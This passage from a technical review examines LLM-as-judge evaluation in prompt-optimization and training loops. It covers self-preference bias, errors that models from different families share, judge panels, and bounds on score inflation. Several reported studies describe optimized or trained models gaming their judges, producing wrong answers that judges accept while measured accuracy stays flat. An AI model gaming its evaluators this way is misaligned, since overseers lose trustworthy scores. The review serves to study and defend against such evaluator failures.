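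The largest figure was for GPT-5 judging responses by GPT-4, a much older model from the same developer. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7. LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. A shared developer is therefore a reason to test for favouritism, but it doesn't reliably predict it. The human labels used for comparison also contain some error, since one annotator labelled each pair and another person only reviewed the label.

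Chen and colleagues tried to avoid preference leakage by testing models from different families than their three reference judges. Some leakage may have remained, because they tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and one of the reference judges was DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1. If DeepSeek-V3 favoured the retrained model's responses, the reference win rate was too high, and the 4.8 points of self-preference they measured were too low.

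They also trained two different types of models on the same dataset, and self-preference fell in both. But the taste that makes a judge overrate its own writing may remain. They define the bonus b as the favour a judge gives its own response minus the favour it gives the rival's. If shared training makes the responses alike, the judge may overrate both equally, and b would fall to zero.

### Why the sizes disagree

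The smallest effect comes from a translation test. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three small judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored from 1 to 5 how well the meaning had survived. Burkert and colleagues compared each judge's score with the average of the other two for the same sentence. Relative to that average, judges gave 0.025 points more to models from their own developer and 0.035 points more to their own translations. Nearly all of the same-developer effect came from Google's judge.

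The contrast with the medical study comes partly from the units. Ranks magnify small differences because answers of nearly equal quality still have to take different places. On the 0-to-5 scale, the medical study's Answer Score Bias averages only 0.17 points across all eight judges, and differences in general strictness cancel out in that average. This is still about five times the translation figure.

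The task probably explains much of the rest. The translation judges saw the original sentence, usually with a statement of the meaning to preserve, which left little room for their own preferences to affect the scores. In PRIMEAPE, self-preference averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but 1.7 for safety. The safety figure should be read with some caution because annotators called 95% of those comparisons a tie.

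Ansari and colleagues also had each of the eight models play the doctor in 200 simulated patient scenarios, then had the same models rank the eight consultations for each scenario. The bias was 0.53 to 0.62 positions, about half its size on the single questions, so the same judges' self-preference can vary with the task. A team that wants to know how much its judge favours a related model has to measure the bias on the team's own replies.

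### Recognition, familiarity and shared belief

Mahbub and Feng tested the recognition hypothesis by trying to disguise the writer. They first asked each judge, in a separate conversation, which of two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, claiming to have written it had a correlation of 0.63 with preferring it. This doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since a judge might also claim to have written whatever it agrees with.

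Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges recognized their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. The swaps could also have made the answers worse, so they showed the same edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer. Those judges' preferences changed much less. Human raters who compared 500 examples found the original and edited versions equal in quality. Restyling code without changing what it did had a similar effect on two Llama judges.

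In the next experiment, the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. This was meant to eliminate the remaining recognition and harmful self-preference, but both rose. Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge picked the one whose content it agreed with.

To put style and belief in conflict, another test attached each model's explanation to the other's choice. The three stronger judges became more willing to accept the rival's correct choice when it came with their own explanation. So wording affects strong judges, even when it supports an answer they had rejected.

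This is why Mahbub and Feng consider it impossible to remove self-preference completely. Doing so would mean separating the judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, and a judge needs those beliefs to judge at all. They propose a more limited goal, which is to keep the judge from relying too heavily on what it already believes. In the shop example, replacing two words with synonyms might remove A's advantage from phrasing, but no number of synonyms would remove the false hygiene rule.

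Chen and colleagues had more success with rewriting, perhaps because their method differed. They had DeepSeek-V3, which was neither judge nor writer, rewrite both responses in a new style. This moved both responses away from the judge's own style, whereas Mahbub and Feng's paraphrases moved the rival's answer towards it. With an "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. The two studies also use different measures, since Chen and colleagues average over all comparisons and Mahbub and Feng look only at those where the judge's answer is wrong.

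A judge could also favour its own model's writing because the text is familiar, without recognising it as its own. Ansari and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges rate text with low perplexity more highly than people do. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually low for the model's own writing. Familiarity could also explain favour towards sibling models and models trained on the judge's outputs, since their writing is probably familiar to the judge too.

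The medical study's results are better explained by familiarity than by deliberate favouritism. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with every writer's name visible, and the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so hiding names does little. Removing the scoring criteria made no clear difference either, with a bias of 1.26 positions on 100 questions. But these results can't distinguish familiarity from unstated recognition or shared medical opinions.

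### From a biased judge to a drifting loop

It is tempting to conclude that a loop whose judge shares a model with the task model or optimizer will drift towards that model's habits while the score climbs. The argument needs four premises:

1. The judge overrates its own model's text.
2. It overrates some of the loop's candidates more than others.
3. The search finds prompts that produce more of what the judge overrates.
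4. Target quality does not rise to match the score.

The static studies support the claim that judges overrate their own model's text, but the size of the effect ranges from a few hundredths of a point to almost three places in a ranking of eight.

These studies mostly compare different models. In prompt optimization, one task model usually writes the outputs for every prompt, so overrating them all equally doesn't change which prompt wins. The studies mostly don't address whether a judge overrates some of a single model's outputs more than others.

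The self-preference bonus seems to vary. In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, two synonyms were enough to change it. Ansari and colleagues found that it also varied with length, but in no consistent direction. Doubling the length of a model's answer was associated with an Answer Rank Bias 0.54 positions lower for single questions, but 0.24 to 0.33 positions higher in the consultations.

The static measurements do not test the premise about the search, because the outputs were written before the judge read them and could not change in response to its verdicts. Wahi's optimizer did find keywords that its judge rewarded, but a judge from another family might have rewarded them too. A shared model could even leave the optimizer less to exploit. If the first prompt already produces text in the judge's preferred style, further rounds can add little, much as Claude Opus 5 had no room to rank its answers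 higher. The essay-revision experiment by Pan and colleagues comes closer to testing the premise, because the author rewrote the text in response to the judge's scores.

If the judge and the task model share a correct belief, a search that strengthens it raises target quality along with the judge's score. PrefPO's task model, judge and optimizer were all OpenAI models, and its prompts still raised accuracy on reasoning questions. If the shared belief is false, like the hygiene rule, the search would raise the score but give more customers the wrong answer.

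Even if a loop did drift, the shared model might not be the cause, since some errors carry over between model families. Finding out would require running the same loop again with an unrelated judge.

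## Using a different model as judge than as optimizer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers use one model to write and another to judge in order to avoid self-preference. Besides the optimizer and the judge, a prompt-optimization loop has a task model and a feedback writer, which explains the scores and is often the judge itself. Any two of these roles can share weights (when they use the same model), a model family, a conversation history or the text of a rubric. Switching the judge to another company's model changes only the weights and the model family.

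| What is shared | Pair where it matters most | Likely failure | Does a judge from another family help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or family | Judge and task model | The judge accepts its own model's phrasing and mistakes | Yes, unless the other family makes the same mistakes |
| Conversation history | Judge and whoever revises the text | The judge's scores drift upwards from round to round | Not by itself |
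| Rubric text | Judge and optimizer | Prompts follow the letter of the criteria | No |

Self-preference depends mainly on the judge and the task model, because the judge reads the task model's output and usually doesn't see the prompt. Suppose the shop's judge and optimizer both run on model A, while model B writes the replies. A's preferences can still affect the replies indirectly, since the optimizer may write prompts that ask for the kind of reply A rates highly.

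Sharing a model between the optimizer and the task model doesn't directly affect the judge, and it may produce edits that suit the task model better. The feedback writer is a harder case because detailed comments can help a search exploit the judge but can also help it make real improvements. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, ran GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. When they replaced the comments on each criterion with a single number, the optimized prompts did worse than the original on new topics.

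### The same model with a fresh context

The essay-revision experiment by Pan and colleagues is evidence about shared history. They ran the five rounds of judging and rewriting on 23 human-written essays, using two instances of GPT-3.5 and, separately, two of GPT-4. The judge rated grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10 and gave an overall score.

The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues tried all four combinations, which gave 92 chains of revisions per model. They hired 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds. Three annotators rated each essay on the judge's rubric, and nobody rated two versions from the same chain. An offline judge, the same model without the history, also scored each version on its own, and its scores did not affect the revisions.

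With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed far above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the annotators'. GPT-4's in-loop scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later revisions, so the two did not move in opposite directions.

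In one published chain, small changes to a student's essay about leading a school choral-speaking team raised the judge's scores. GPT-3.5 changed "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled loudly" and made similar edits throughout, and the score for detail rose from 5 to 8. After the judge also asked for deeper reflection, the next version added two sentences at the end about trust and leadership, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

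Pan and colleagues suspect that because the author and judge are the same model, they misread the rubric in the same way and drift towards essays that both overrate. But the offline judge had the same weights and rubric and did not overrate the essays, so the inflation seems to have depended on the history as well. The in-loop judge may have given credit for following its advice, although the experiment didn't test that.

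When the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the in-loop judge and the annotators was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because the gap was significant when both saw one round but not when one of them saw three. But each combination had only 23 chains, so a real gap could have failed to reach significance.

The experiment always used the same model as author and judge, so it supports giving the judge a fresh context more directly than it supports choosing a judge from a different model family. A prompt optimizer that opens a new conversation for every score already gives the judge a fresh context. In PrefPO, history passes only from the judge to the optimizer.

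### Wrong answers that convince other families

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the judge scored each answer separately in a fresh context, but this did not protect it. The loop trained the weights of Qwen3-4B. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions and judged them itself, without reference answers. Training then paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and made the accepted one more likely. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a fixed answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning.

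After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 other questions, using an exact-match check that was hidden from the judge. The judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. So the gap widened because of rewarding the judge's verdicts rather than because of the training method.

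How large can such a gap get? Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Then:

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, correct or not. In one of Zhou's runs, f was 0.906 and m was about 0.035 after training. With an accuracy of 0.20, the formula gives a gap of 0.72, close to the average gap of 0.735 over three runs.

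The inequality holds for any judge, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. Zhou's version uses the accuracy before training, so it could fail if training made the model worse. The inequality shows which tasks leave room for inflated scores. When the model could reason step by step, it answered 84% of a related set of questions correctly, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was 9. If 95% of the shop's replies are sound, a pass-or-fail judge can't overstate that share by more than five points, whichever company made the judge.

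Zhou then gave the answers from before and after training to judges that had not been used in training. The share of correct answers accepted can be calculated from the other two published figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (judge in training) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% | 36.0 → 10.2 |
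| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% | 20.7 → 5.1 |

False-positive rates rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for the Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Gemma had less room to get worse because it accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers before training. Training closed about two-thirds of the remaining distance to 100%, slightly more than for Qwen3-8B, so Gemma's smaller rise is weak evidence that judges from unrelated families are harder to fool. Only Llama was clearly more resistant, and it also began to reject more correct answers. After training, both unrelated judges were much worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones than Qwen3-14B, which is from the writer's own family.

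Errors also transferred in the other direction. When Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, its pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs. Zhou had Qwen3-4B rescore the answers from two of those three runs, and Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other.

In these tests the outside judge scored the answers only after training. Zhou also trained the Qwen model directly against a Llama judge, and the final gap was 0.40, versus 0.61 when Qwen judged itself. Much of that difference may come from Llama's strictness. If Llama's acceptance rates in the table also held for these questions, the gap under the Llama judge was about 0.26 before training, while the gap under Qwen's own judge started at 0.44. Training would then have widened the gap by 0.14 under the Llama judge and by 0.17 under Qwen's own. That 0.03 difference is too small to attribute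 to using a separate judge, because the Llama runs had a standard deviation of 0.09.

A judge's instructions can matter more than its model family. In a best-of-N test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and unit tests determined which were correct. When Qwen3-1.7B also judged the programs and picked the best, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.59. The gap was 0.52 with Gemma as judge and 0.38 with Qwen3-8B. With Llama, it was −0.11 under a strict instruction, meaning Llama rejected too many programs, and +0.72 under a more lenient one.

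Requiring judges from three model families to agree didn't solve the problem on the mathematics questions either, but making the judge commit to its own answer first nearly solved it. A prompt optimizer has less control over individual answers than weight training, so it may not produce errors this convincing. But the best-of-N result shows that the problem can occur without changing any weights.

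### Do other families make the same mistakes?

The argument for using an unrelated judge is that models with a common origin share errors, that the optimizer's search finds those errors, and that models from another family don't make them. Kim and colleagues tested the first claim by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they had both answered wrongly. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more.

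The search also finds errors, at least sometimes. Zhou's control run shows this for weight training, and Wahi reports the keyword case for prompt optimization.

The assumption that a judge from another model family won't share the task model's errors is weak. On the Hugging Face data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For 71 models on HELM, a Stanford benchmark, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, but a judge that shares the task model's error is a problem for the developer whatever the cause.

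Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies. In their regression on HELM, agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company added only 2.2 points. A stronger judge from another company should make fewer errors, but its remaining errors are more likely to match those of a strong task model.

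Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such similarity affects a judge's verdicts. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models choose the same option with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Take two models that each get half of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on a correct answer 25% of the time and on a wrong one about 8% of the time, or 33% in total. If they actually agree on 60%, CAPA is 0.4. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

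Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without reference answers. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of that, because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained when accuracy was held constant. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues conclude that using a judge from outside the group being compared is not enough. They also find that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

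Both studies used fixed answers to questions with a correct solution. Models may be less likely to share a weakness for certain keywords or a particular tone than to share a factual mistake. At the shop, with a judge from another company, A would probably lose the five wins it owed to its phrasing. It would lose the seven that rest on the false hygiene rule only if the new judge gets the law right.

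### Changing the judge inside a prompt-optimization loop

Two experiments from 2026 varied the judge in prompt optimization, with conflicting results. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) optimized a prompt for reasoning about moral dilemmas. The judge counted the affected parties and the uncertainties that each output named, and the search targeted at least four parties and two uncertainties. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the task model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the optimizer. Haiku was also the judge in one run, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the judge in the other.

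On Haiku's outputs, the prompt from the Haiku-judged run averaged 6.2 affected parties by Haiku's count and 5.4 by Grok's. The prompt from the Grok-judged run averaged 6.6 by Haiku's count and 6.1 by Grok's, and its outputs were shorter. Even the Haiku judge counted more parties under the prompt tuned to Grok. Cooper and Velásquez recommend using a judge from a different vendor than the task model.

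One run per judge is weak evidence for that advice. The Grok-judged search also ran for seven rounds, while the stopping rule ended the other after four. The winning prompt asks for at least six parties and the other for at least five, which could explain most of the difference in the number of parties named. No people rated the outputs, so it isn't known whether naming more parties improved the reasoning.

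The Grok-judged prompt may also have favoured its judge. When Grok wrote the outputs, Haiku counted 0.57 more parties than Grok did under the Haiku-judged prompt, but 0.21 fewer under the Grok-judged one. Cooper and Velásquez interpret this as Haiku counting less generously, but the same shift would appear if the Grok-judged prompt had fitted Grok's way of counting.

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used questions from Swiss law exams. Each of four task models rewrote its own prompts over six rounds, once with Qwen3-32B as judge and once with DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100, when DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers to 2,541 test questions.

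| Task model and optimizer | Qwen judge in the loop | DeepSeek judge in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +7.17 | +3.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.92 | +4.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.50 | +2.79 |
| Qwen3-235B | +12.06 | +5.97 |

The two Qwen task models did worse with DeepSeek in the loop, even though DeepSeek also scored the test. Qwen3-32B did better when it was also the optimizer and judge. This suggests that a related judge is not the main danger, because otherwise both models should have done better with DeepSeek.

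Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to how strict the judges are. The Qwen judge is more lenient, and its feedback led to flexible prompts that tell the model to identify the type of question first. DeepSeek's stricter feedback led to prompts full of prohibitions and details from particular cases, such as which articles of the criminal code to leave out of a defamation question. With only two judges, the effect of leniency can't be separated from the effects of their other differences. The evidence on quality is also limited. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed ten of the most improved answers and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but also longer, and both judges may score answers higher just for being longer.

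Lumer and colleagues kept one judge in the loop and changed only the final scorer. All the models in their loop came from OpenAI, but the optimized prompts still beat the originals when a judge from another model family scored the reports. Their reward left less room for the judge's taste than most, because a wrong answer set the score to zero and code checked whether the cited pages existed.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a similar test of its optimizer, PDO, against a rival, SPO. A Llama 3.3 judge had given ten PDO prompts an average of 4.68 and ten SPO prompts 4.50, and judges from other model families also put PDO ahead. Their agreement makes it less likely that PDO's lead came from a quirk of the Llama judge. Either set could still be overfitted, because the Llama judge had scored both during optimization and may have given both inflated scores.

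## Panels of judges and the errors they share

A developer who can't be sure that any one judge is reliable can have several judges score every output and combine their verdicts. If one judge overrates stock phrases and another underrates apologies, averaging their scores reduces the effect of each bias. This works as long as the judges err on different outputs.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced a single large judge such as GPT-4 with a panel of smaller models from separate families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed the large judge, showed less favouritism towards its own models' outputs and cost less than a seventh as much. Some later systems use extra judges only when needed. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with a cheap judge and passes an output to a stronger one when the cheap judge has low confidence.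 The paper also objects that merging a panel's verdicts into one score hides disagreements between judges, which could be a useful signal.

### Combining the verdicts

Suppose three judges rate two replies to the customer with the opened headphones. One reply offers the invented "individual review", which the third judge treats as suspect. The other only explains the 14-day limit politely.

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Judges giving 7 or more | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
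|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers "individual review" | 9, 8, 4 | 7.0 | 2 of 3 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Explains the limit | 7, 7, 6 | 6.7 | 2 of 3 | 6 | 6.2 |

Taking the mean of the three scores ranks the invented procedure higher, and a majority vote with a pass mark of 7 accepts both replies. Taking the minimum ranks the honest reply higher, as does penalising disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. Under either of these cautious rules, however, one judge's oddly low score can make a good reply lose. The rules help here only because the third judge gave the invented procedure a low score. If it had also given the invented procedure a 9, every rule would have scored that reply higher.

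### How many judges a panel is worth

Write each judge's score as the reply's true quality plus an error. Suppose that the errors average zero, that every judge's error has the same variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they rise and fall together. The variance of the mean of J errors is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

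variance of the mean error = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)rσ²] / J² = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)r] / J

For independent judges, the variance would be σ²/J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)r]

The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for people in a sample who resemble one another. With r = 0.5, three judges count as 3/2 = 1.5 independent judges, and nine count as 9/5 = 1.8. As J grows, the result approaches 1/r, so a panel with this r never counts as more than 2. If one judge is typically off by 1 point, the average of nine is typically off by 0.75 and the average of a thousand by 0.71.

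Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven families. Each judge decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge's answer as an error when it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39.

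| Judges | Effective number if r = 0.5 | Effective number measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.56 (extrapolated) |

Kohli repeated the test on other sentences, on a task of choosing the more likely of two explanations, and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two replies. He also simulated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the nine judges had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently.

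| Task | Effective number | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better reply (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody knows which judge is best without the correct labels. On the MNLI pairs, the nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so the majority vote was 4.5 points better than picking a judge at random. A panel is a reasonable choice for a developer who has no labels, but a developer with a few hundred labels can find the best judge and may do better using it alone.

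Some of the shared error comes from questions that people also dispute. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI pairs, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. But 36 of those 51 were in the third of the pairs on which the human labellers disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the judges' answer, so it is debatable whether the judges were wrong there. The judges' errors were still correlated on clear cases, since the nine counted as only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

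More elaborate voting methods recovered little of the lost accuracy. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered the MNLI result to 70.7% but raised the likelier-explanation result by 0.8 points. Weights chosen to cancel correlated errors raised the RewardBench result to 94.1% but lowered the likelier-explanation result to 86.2%.

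The choice of judges matters more. Errors by two judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 across companies, but the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, those seven counted as 1.93 independent judges, fewer than the 2.09 for an average panel of seven. The best-chosen three counted as 1.95, about the same as an average five. It is therefore better to choose judges by their measured error correlation than by company, although a low correlation doesn't help if the judge is bad.

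Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict slightly lowered both the effective number, to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%. These results all come from fixed material with short, definite answers, and Kohli warns that errors may be either less or more correlated when judges assess open-ended writing. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Their successors are more accurate but may not be more independent, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their mistakes.

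### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

A developer might hope to spot the panel's bad scores by looking for outputs that divide the judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this can and can't find. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c, which is the same for every judge, and an individual part u, which is independent from judge to judge. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If no judge is generally stricter than the others, then:

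variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding judges reduces the individual part of the panel's error but not the shared part. The second formula doesn't include the shared part, so a panel can look more consistent than another and be much less accurate. This can happen with two panels of four judges. In the first, the errors are purely individual, with a variance of 4, so the panel's mean error has a variance of 1 and the average disagreement is 3. In the second, the shared part has a variance of 4 and the individual part has a variance of 0.4, so the mean error has a variance of 4.1 and the average disagreement is only 0.3.

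No statistic computed from the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share equally. Suppose all three of the shop's judges give the "individual review" reply a 9. The reply may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge has overrated it by four points. The scores are the same either way. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that the scores don't change if you add any amount to an output's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the panel, such as the judgment of an employee who knows the shop's procedures, or an assumption about how the errors are structured.

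Disagreement among judges is still useful for finding individual errors. On Kohli's MNLI pairs, the majority vote was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% when they didn't. Of its 280 mistakes, 251 were on disputed pairs. A person who reviewed every disputed pair would have caught those 251, but would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 pairs.

These proportions come from unoptimized material. A search that keeps whatever the panel scores highly will tend to collect outputs that all the judges rate well, including those they all overrate. Sending a person only the disputed outputs would then miss these shared errors. Afrin and Shihab likewise point out that filtering out outputs with high disagreement can discard hard but honest cases and keep those on which every judge is confidently wrong.

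### How fast the overstatement can grow

The variance describes a typical output, but a search returns the output with the highest score, which is likely to be one that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for best-of-N selection. For K candidates, the expected overstatement of the winner, meaning its panel score minus its true quality, satisfies

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K)

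Here b is the panel's average generosity on that question, log is the natural logarithm, and v measures how much the panel's mean error varies between candidates. If the errors follow a normal distribution, v is the variance from the formulas above.

The square root comes from how rare large errors are. Apart from b, the winner's overstatement can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates. The chance that one candidate's error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2v), so the chance that any of the K does is at most K times that. This bound is at least 1 until t reaches √(2v log K), and then it falls quickly.

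For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 point per judge, r = 0.5 and b = 0, the bound works out as follows:

| Candidates (K) | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 4,096 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

A larger panel lowers the bound for any given number of candidates, but searching more candidates soon cancels the gain. The bound is the same for nine judges and 42 candidates as for one judge and eight candidates.

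Choosing the candidate the panel scores highest, instead of the truly best one, loses at most 2√(2v log K) in expected quality. This bound doesn't include b because raising every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

These results rest on assumptions that a real loop may not meet. One is that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. A judge that is nearly always right but badly overrates one rare output, as in Wahi's invented example, can have a small error variance and still require a much larger v. The bounds can also be well above the actual values. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average quality loss never exceeded 12% of its bound.

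The theorem also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided that, given everything the search has seen, each new candidate's errors still average zero and have the same limit on their spread. A prompt optimizer that uses the judges' comments will probably break this condition. If the judges overrate "individual review" and the optimizer adds it to the prompt in response to their comments, the next replies have a positive expected error before the judges score them. The bound then no longer applies, and the overstatement can grow faster.

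In prompt optimization, averaging scores over many questions already removes much of the random error, so a panel is mainly useful for reducing the effect of a judge's consistent preferences. It can do this only if some of its members don't share those preferences.

### What the audits of real judges found

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of reward models, which are networks trained on people's preferences to score outputs. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics questions, and only about 3% of the answers were right. Perfect selection would have picked a right answer for 37% of the questions. Averaging the scores of five reward models picked a right answer for 10.0%, and the best single reward model, chosen on separate data, did so for 7.5%. Using the minimum score and penalizing disagreement between the models each reached 10.8%, one question more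 than averaging. No rule was clearly better or worse than plain averaging.

The five-member panel outperformed the individual reward models by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also overrated the selected answers by less than single models did. The benefit is real but small, and it was measured on one task with a very weak writer.

An earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab compared one reward model with a panel of four, using another reward model to measure quality. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. At 32 candidates, the panel reduced the overstatement of quality by 33% for one writer and 46% for another, but it reduced the quality loss by only 10% and 16%. A panel can therefore make the reported score more accurate without making the selected outputs much better. Afrin and Shihab treat these figures as descriptive because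 they ran only one panel of each kind and could not compare results question by question from the saved data.

Another guarantee drops the assumption about rare errors and requires only that scores fall within a fixed range. On the mathematics questions it was correct but useless, because 80 pairs of answers were too few to estimate the error variance and every limit came out as wide as the scoring scale. A useful estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

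### Training against a panel

The hardest test of a panel comes from Zhou's experiment, in which a Qwen model learned through weight training to satisfy its own judgments. A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B scored the answers, and an answer passed only if all three accepted it. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. Across all three runs, it accepted an average of 65% after training.

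The panel was only slightly stricter than Llama, its strictest member. In the mildest run, Llama alone accepted 57% of the trained model's wrong answers and 65% of the correct ones, while the whole panel accepted 55% and 64%. The other two judges rejected hardly anything that Llama accepted.

Correlation explains only part of this failure. The correlation between any two judges' verdicts on the wrong answers was between 0.29 and 0.38, so the effective number of independent judges was roughly 1.8 instead of three. All three judges accepted 581 wrong answers. If their verdicts had been independent, all three would still have accepted about 497, or 47% of the wrong answers, because after training each judge accepted so many on its own. The effective number describes how errors vary around their average, so it gives no protection when a search raises that average for every judge at once.

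The errors were also new. On 255 questions, all three judges accepted a wrong answer from the trained model, though they had not all accepted its earlier answer. On 117 of those, none had accepted the earlier answer. Testing the panel before training would not have revealed these cases.

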